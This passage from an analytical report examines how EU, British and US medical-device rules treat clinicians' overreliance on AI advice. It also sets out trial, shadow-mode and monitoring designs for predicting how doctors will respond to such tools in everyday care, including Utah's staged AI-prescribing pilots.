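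Makers manage risk using another standard, ISO 14971. They add each use error found in testing to their risk assessment and later update it with evidence from routine use.

Much of this depends on the maker's judgement. The MHRA guidance lets makers test every scenario in which a use error could cause harm, or only those in which the harm would be most severe. Advice on sample size is in a companion technical report, not in the standard. The guidance cites the same Faulkner study as FDA to support testing 15 people per user group, but it accepts other numbers if the maker can justify them. It sets no maximum rate of use error.

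The maker also largely decides whether to test for overreliance. The standard defines use error much as FDA does, and is just as unclear about whether accepting a harmful dose recommendation counts. The definition excludes unexpected results caused by a device malfunction, so a maker might argue that the software was at fault, not the doctor. That argument is weak when the AI works as designed but is right only 90% of the time, because the maker knows that some advice will be wrong and expects the doctor to catch it.

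A maker would rarely be convincing if it instead called uncritical acceptance "abnormal use", the standard's term for deliberate violations that no reasonable interface design could prevent. A doctor who misses an error because the tool is usually right has not deliberately broken any rule, and the experiments on presentation show that interface design can change how often clinicians follow AI.

The rules also give makers a practical reason to stay with simulation. In its guidance, the MHRA considers simulation usually adequate and warns that a UK usability study in which clinicians use an unapproved device on patients may count as a clinical investigation, which needs approval from the regulator and an ethics committee. This requirement protects patients from untested software, but it also means that summative evaluation will seldom show how doctors behave when their decisions affect a real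 patient.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act demands

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, these include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs a third-party assessment. Most AI devices need one, so their makers will have to comply with both laws. Some Class I devices, whose makers can certify them without a notified body, may not count as high-risk.

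Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It lists what the people responsible for oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table adds examples of what a maker might provide for an insulin tool and of evidence that would show whether it works.

| Overseers must be able to | What the maker could provide | What would show that it works |
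|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits | Accuracy figures for different kinds of patient | Doctors can say where the tool is likely to fail |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A warning or a training module | Doctors reject more wrong doses without rejecting more right ones |
| Interpret the output correctly | Units and dates beside each dose | Doctors read the dose correctly in a simulation |
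| Disregard or override the output | A button to reject the dose | Doctors reject the dose when it is wrong |
| Interrupt the system | A way to switch it off | Staff can switch it off in time |

Everything in the middle column is a design feature that an assessor could check without observing any clinical decisions. Such a check is probably enough to satisfy a literal reading of Article 14, which requires that overseers can remain aware of a possible tendency to over-rely. It does not require that they over-rely less, and it sets no limit on how often they may follow wrong advice.

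The article could reasonably be read more strictly. It requires oversight to be effective and to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health. Article 9 of the Act separately requires makers to manage foreseeable risks and to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. If a maker identifies overreliance as a risk and adds a warning to reduce it, the maker probably cannot show that the warning works without testing whether clinicians still accept wrong advice.

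The literal reading seems more likely to prevail in practice, because a requirement to measure reliance would arise only indirectly, from the maker's own risk assessment. That would leave a gap, since awareness is weak protection. Flawed LLM advice misled physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study even though they had been trained in AI. The European Commission could narrow the gap through its guidelines on the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which are to cover Article 14.

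The Act will also require hospitals to assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Hospitals already have a more general duty to support their staff's AI literacy, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that this duty does not require anyone to reach a particular level.

### The new date, and a proposal that could change the duty

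Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postpones the high-risk requirements for AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the amendment in the Official Journal of 24 July 2026 as Regulation 2026/1744. The previous date was 2 August 2027. (Some summaries give 2026, which was the date for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment.)

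Under the amended Act, a system already on the market before the new date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to Cuatrecasas, a maker that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before that date can keep selling identical units. An insulin tool that goes on sale in July 2028 could therefore remain available for years without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and these may include many tools for public hospitals.

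Which tools the new rules cover will depend largely on what counts as a significant change in design. Retraining a model can alter how doctors rely on it even when the interface stays the same, as in the example of lesion-detection software whose update raises more alarms. If regulators treat retraining as a minor change, the tools that change most often could stay outside the new rules.

The Commission could also narrow these requirements before they apply, because the amendment lets it limit AI Act duties where product law already gives equivalent protection. The amendment also requires guidelines by 1 August 2027 on avoiding duplication between the AI Act and product law. The Medical Device Regulation is hard to call equivalent on automation bias, because its rules on use error do not mention it.

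In December 2025 the Commission proposed a separate revision of the device rules, COM(2025) 1023, which goes further. Taylor Wessing reports that it would make those rules the primary framework for AI devices and apply the AI Act only to a limited extent. MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's trade association, has long wanted AI requirements placed in device law alone. The 2026 amendment did not do this, and in June the association described the revision of the device rules as still under way.

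The change would not necessarily abolish the duty on automation bias. The 2026 amendment made a similar change for machinery, but it also requires the Commission to add the AI Act's main requirements, including those on oversight, to the machinery rules. The same might happen for medical devices. Unless lawmakers adopt the proposal or the Commission limits the duty, Article 14 will apply in full to new AI devices from 2 August 2028.

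### The British position

Great Britain still applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which implement the directives that preceded the EU's current Regulation; different rules apply in Northern Ireland. The 2002 Regulations' wording on use error is almost the same as the EU Regulation's, with the same duties to consider the environment and the users' knowledge and training. The MHRA's human-factors guidance explains how to meet these duties but is not mandatory. Its examples of devices with risky interfaces are infusion pumps, ventilators, defibrillators and auto-injectors, whose users mostly have to operate them correctly rather than decide whether to believe their output.

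Some of its advice still suits AI well. The guidance warns that people have difficulty accurately reporting what they do, and suggests watching them use devices in their usual settings. The sepsis experiment is consistent with this, since doctors' stated enthusiasm for AI did not predict how closely they followed it. A maker that relied on a satisfaction survey would therefore not learn how closely doctors follow its AI.

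The larger difference from the EU is who checks the software. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that makers themselves declare many AI products to be Class I, and that some of these may need more oversight before use. The same treatment tool could therefore need a notified body's review in Germany but only its maker's own declaration in England.

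The criticism comes from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an advisory body that the MHRA set up. Its chair, Alastair Denniston, was also one of the researchers on the Penda Health trial. The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. One is that the MHRA should guide makers on human factors when they develop, design and test AI devices, according to *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), a statement from HSSIB, England's patient safety investigator. The charity Patient Safety Learning reports that health professionals also told the Commission that poor training in AI increases the risk of automation bias.

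On 6 October the government agreed to take forward all 44 recommendations, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). The law has not changed yet. According to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), the MHRA is due to publish draft guidance on planned changes to AI devices by December 2026, consult on classification by spring 2027, and issue further guidance on several subjects, including human factors, mostly during 2027.

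The most promising idea for measuring reliance is staged authorisation, which the press release *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would use a new AI model under close supervision until it proved safe in practice. During this stage, researchers could observe how clinicians respond to the model with real patients, before it received full authorisation. But clinicians may check advice more carefully under supervision, so good results might not last. Monitoring would have to cover clinicians' decisions as well as the model's accuracy, which can stay the same while doctors become less careful.

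The current position in the EU and Great Britain is as follows:

| | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| What makers have to examine | Use-related risks and clinical evidence, plus human oversight for most new AI devices from 2 August 2028 | Use-related risks and clinical evidence |
| Whom they test | Representative users under IEC 62366-1, with no number set by law | Every user group, with 15 people per group as a guide |
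| Must they measure how often users follow wrong advice? | No explicit duty, and Article 14 probably doesn't create one | No explicit duty, with new human-factors guidance expected mostly in 2027 |

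## How could a trial be designed to predict everyday performance?

US, EU and British rules don't clearly require makers to predict how clinicians will respond to an AI tool in everyday care. Researchers could still design a trial for that purpose. They would report results separately for each type of case and clinician, and a hospital would weight those results by how common each type is on its own wards:

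Expected performance in the clinic = Σ (performance in the trial for a type × that type's share of decisions in the clinic)

The Σ means the sum over all types. In this invented example, a trial recruits mostly senior doctors and makes 40% of the AI's recommendations wrong. The clinic employs mostly junior doctors, and its AI is wrong 10% of the time.

| Type of decision | Accuracy in the trial | Share in the trial | Share in the clinic |
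|---|---|---|---|
| Senior doctor, AI right | 95% | 45% | 27% |
| Senior doctor, AI wrong | 65% | 30% | 3% |
| Junior doctor, AI right | 90% | 15% | 63% |
| Junior doctor, AI wrong | 40% | 10% | 7% |

Overall accuracy in the trial is about 80%, but the forecast for the clinic is 87%, because the AI's lower error rate more than offsets the effect of less experienced staff. A hospital that adjusted only for its less experienced staff would wrongly lower the forecast to 74%.

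Research on causal inference gives this method a formal basis. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) defines a result as transportable if researchers can calculate it for a second population using experiments and observations from the first, but only observations from the second. The hospital therefore only has to find out how common each type of decision is, without repeating the trial.

### The assumption that fails most easily

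The formula assumes that, within each type, clinicians behave the same way in the clinic as they did in the trial. The derivations in *External Validity* (2015) depend on a similar condition, that the population a case comes from makes no further difference once the type is known.

In a study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory. Sorting the images into finer types would not have removed this difference, because the images were identical in both settings.

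Overall accuracy can also hide such a failure. Suppose the doctors in the example get used to good advice, and their accuracy when the AI is wrong falls by 20 percentage points. The clinic's overall accuracy drops only from 87% to 85%, but wrong decisions after wrong advice rise from about 53 to 73 per 1,000 decisions.

*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) warns against reweighting when researchers haven't measured something that changes the tool's effect, when the hospital lacks data on its own patients, or when the trial and the hospital share too few types of patient. For example, a trial without night shifts provides no figure for nights. Using more types makes the assumption more believable but leaves fewer decisions in each. Separating day from night in the example would turn four types into eight.

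### Using shadow mode to measure the shares

Shadow mode, in which the AI runs on current patients with its output hidden, can measure the share of each type of case in a clinic. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* notes that this method captures the real mix of cases, which older training data may not. It can also be fairly easy to arrange. The NHS hospitals in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* could approve it as a service evaluation because it left their existing workflows unchanged.

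Shadow mode also records what clinicians decide without seeing the AI's recommendations. If experts judge which decisions and recommendations were right, researchers can calculate the share of cases in which only the clinician was right and the share in which only the AI was. The earlier accuracy formula multiplies the first share by relative self-reliance (RSR) and the second by relative AI reliance (RAIR). Researchers can therefore get the shares from a shadow run and the two rates from an experiment.

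The shares may change once clinicians see the output. Fosset and colleagues give the example of a sepsis alert that prompts earlier treatment, which changes the patient's later measurements and therefore the AI's later predictions. *High Time for Pathology AI* adds that silent running can suggest benefits to workflow but can't directly establish that the AI reduces workload or reporting time.

Shadow mode has practical and ethical problems too. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found no formal guidance for silent trials, so two hospitals may use the term for quite different tests. *Transforming sepsis management* raises the problem of consent when a trial withholds potentially useful alerts from some patients' clinicians, as Penda's study did for its comparison group. Withholding alerts is easier to defend while nobody knows whether they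 help.

### Trials in ordinary care

A pragmatic trial depends less on the assumption that clinicians will behave the same way in routine care, because it measures their behaviour under similar conditions. Clinicians treat their usual patients, with the usual interruptions, and can ignore the tool.

In a stepped-wedge trial, every clinic starts without the AI and switches to it at a randomly chosen time. Researchers can compare each clinic with its own past and with clinics that have not yet switched. The design can also help to show how habits form, as in this simplified schedule:

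| | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | No AI | Months 1–3 of use | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 |
| Clinic B | No AI | No AI | Months 1–3 of use | Months 4–6 |
| Clinic C | No AI | No AI | No AI | Months 1–3 of use |

Between October and December, clinic A has had the tool for at least six months, while clinic C is just starting to use it. If A's clinicians accept more wrong advice than C's, habit is one possible reason. With only three clinics, the difference could equally come from other differences between them, so a real trial would need many more clinics. It would also need to continue well after the last clinic starts using the tool, or it would observe that clinic only while the tool was new.

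Fosset and colleagues describe a stepped-wedge trial by Manz and colleagues in which clinicians received an AI's predictions of which cancer patients were likely to die, along with nudges to act on them. The clinicians had more conversations with high-risk patients about the goals of their care. Because the trial tested the predictions and nudges together, a hospital that adopted the model without the nudges could not count on the same effect.

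### The same clinicians before and after launch

Even a good pragmatic trial doesn't show whether an earlier experiment would have predicted its results. To find out, researchers need to test clinicians in a simulation before launch and then follow the same people at work.

Each clinician would need to see many cases. Suppose a doctor's true RSR is 70% and the simulation gives her 20 chances to resist wrong advice. Her measured score could easily fall between 50% and 90%. A poor match between simulation scores and behaviour at work might then be due to random error rather than a real change in behaviour.

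Repeating the simulation six months after launch, with new cases of similar difficulty, would help to separate the effect of habit from that of the setting. If doctors accept more wrong advice than they did the first time in the same mock ward, the setting can't explain the change. Fosset and colleagues suggest using simulation to train clinicians on past examples of AI failures, and hospitals that do so could collect these measurements in the same sessions.

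### Planted errors and natural errors

Planting errors in the AI's advice is the quickest way to measure overreliance, because researchers know which advice is wrong and can include as much of it as they need. But they can't ethically do this on a real ward, where a doctor who missed a wrong dose could harm a patient.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem when studying image reading. Evans and colleagues added test mammograms to radiologists' normal workload, and researchers could do the same with test images that carry wrong AI advice, as long as no patient is waiting for the result. This method would rarely work for treatment decisions, since the doctor usually meets the patient.

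The alternative is to wait for the AI's natural errors. They are also more realistic, because planted errors are often cruder than the mistakes a working tool makes. But a good tool makes few of them. Suppose researchers want to estimate an RSR of about 65% to within 5 percentage points. They need about 350 cases in which the AI was wrong and the clinician was initially right. If clinicians working alone would be right in 70% of the cases that the AI gets wrong, the total number of recommendations required is:

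| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Recommendations needed |
|---|---|
| One-third, as in some simulations | 1,500 |
| 5% | 10,000 |
| 1% | 50,000 |

The real numbers would be higher, because decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar. Experts would also have to find the errors. If the software records what the clinician decided before seeing the advice, the experts can skip every case where the clinician and AI agreed from the start, because those cases don't count towards RSR.

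### What to record

DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for early, small-scale studies in which an AI system's advice affects real patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, developed it with 151 experts from 18 countries. It covers much of what a forecast needs, but not everything:

| What to record for each decision | Why it matters | Closest DECIDE-AI item |
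|---|---|---|
| Clinician's first decision | Separates reliance from agreement | Changes of mind after AI advice, "if applicable" |
| Advice shown | Shows what the clinician could have relied on | The system's version, its output and how it appeared |
| Final decision | Gives follow and switch rates | Agreement with the AI, and reasons for departing from it |
| Whether advice and decision were right | Gives RAIR and RSR | Significant errors by the AI or its users, and how often they occurred |
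| Time taken | Can reveal acceptance without reading | None specifically |

For LLMs, the record should include the exact text, because answers can differ even when the question is identical.

Asking clinicians for a first decision could itself change their behaviour. Researchers could ask for a first decision in a randomly chosen tenth of cases and check whether the final decisions in those cases differ from the rest.

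DECIDE-AI also recommends reporting each user's exposure to the system, as well as learning curves, which plot performance against experience. Vasey and colleagues point out that knowing how trust develops helps researchers decide when to start collecting data in a larger trial. They left trust off the checklist because it has no commonly accepted measure. The guideline covers only reporting, not study design, so a team could complete every item without having enough AI errors to estimate RSR.

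No revised version appears to have replaced the 2022 guideline. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a review from October 2026, still presents it as the guideline for early live evaluation. The review urges researchers not to wait until they have established the AI's accuracy before documenting how clinicians review, override or act on its advice.

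### Monitoring and staged review after release

Fosset and colleagues distinguish between monitoring a model's technical performance and monitoring what happens to patients. A model can stay accurate but stop benefiting patients, for instance because clinicians no longer act on its alerts. This may take a long time to show up in patient outcomes, so logging clinicians' responses could provide an earlier warning.

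Monitoring works best if the hospital decides beforehand what will trigger action. In one of Fosset and colleagues' examples, a sepsis model becomes less reliable for patients aged 70 or over. The hospital turns off alerts for that group, corrects the model, runs it silently for seven days and then restores the alerts.

Utah is trying a version of this for prescribing. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI prescribes acne creams and gels without a doctor writing the prescription. Physicians check its work in stages, according to Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026):

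| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 400 | Weekly review after the AI has sent the prescriptions |
| 3 | All later patients | Monthly check of at least 10% of prescriptions |

A pilot of this kind can leave the first stage only if physicians and the AI agree at least 95% of the time and the AI has missed no case that its rules should have stopped. A severe adverse event returns the system to full physician review. The company reports to the state every month.

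Loosening review as evidence accumulates is sensible, but physicians' agreement with the AI is a weak test. Agreement is a kind of follow rate, and some of it may be overreliance if physicians see the AI's prescription before forming their own view. Having them prescribe independently for a sample of patients would give better evidence. The numbers are also small, so agreement on 95 of 100 prescriptions is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 89% to 98%.

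The final stage could miss rare errors. If one prescription in 200 contained a serious mistake and the AI wrote 1,000 a month, a 10% check would have about a 40% chance of including any of the five mistakes. Those odds may be acceptable for acne cream but not for insulin.

In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser says the company had already tested more than 10,000 cases. Such tests can provide a lot of evidence about the AI's accuracy, but little about how carefully physicians will check its work after months of seeing few mistakes.

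An earlier Utah pilot, run by Doctronic, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew in the first five months. The sample was small, and Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the recommendations. The state has since raised the requirement for loosening review from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 in each group of medications. The change follows the same logic as the reweighting formula, since good results with one type of drug may not carry over to another.

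### The cost of waiting

More demanding trials delay useful tools, and patients who would have benefited lose out. The models tested may also be out of date by the time the results appear. Fosset and colleagues note that a randomised trial typically takes at least a year. Medical practice can also change in that time. When international guidelines redefined sepsis in 2016, models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one.

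Delaying a carefully tested tool doesn't necessarily keep AI out of the clinic either, because doctors may be left using one that nobody has tested for the task. *Rethinking Guideline Delivery in Nephrology* questions whether peer-reviewed research can keep up with AI, and cites an American Medical Association survey in which 66% of physicians reported using AI tools regularly.

This is a strong objection to spending years testing one fixed version before release. It is a weaker objection to combining shadow mode, smaller experiments and monitoring, because an update doesn't make all the evidence obsolete. A shadow run can measure the new model's accuracy fairly quickly. Researchers could then combine that result with existing data on clinicians' responses, as long as the advice looks similar and appears about as often. If the update doubles the number of alerts or makes the wording more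 persuasive, they need to measure those responses again.

Trials can also allow for model updates. In an adaptive platform trial, researchers add new versions of a model as they appear and drop old ones under rules set in advance. Fosset and colleagues would let low-risk models that have performed reliably elsewhere go from a feasibility study straight to monitored use, but would still require trials for new or high-risk models. A year's delay is easier to justify for a tool that recommends vasopressor doses than for one that recommends acne cream, because a single wrong vasopressor dose can kill a patient before anyone notices a pattern of errors.
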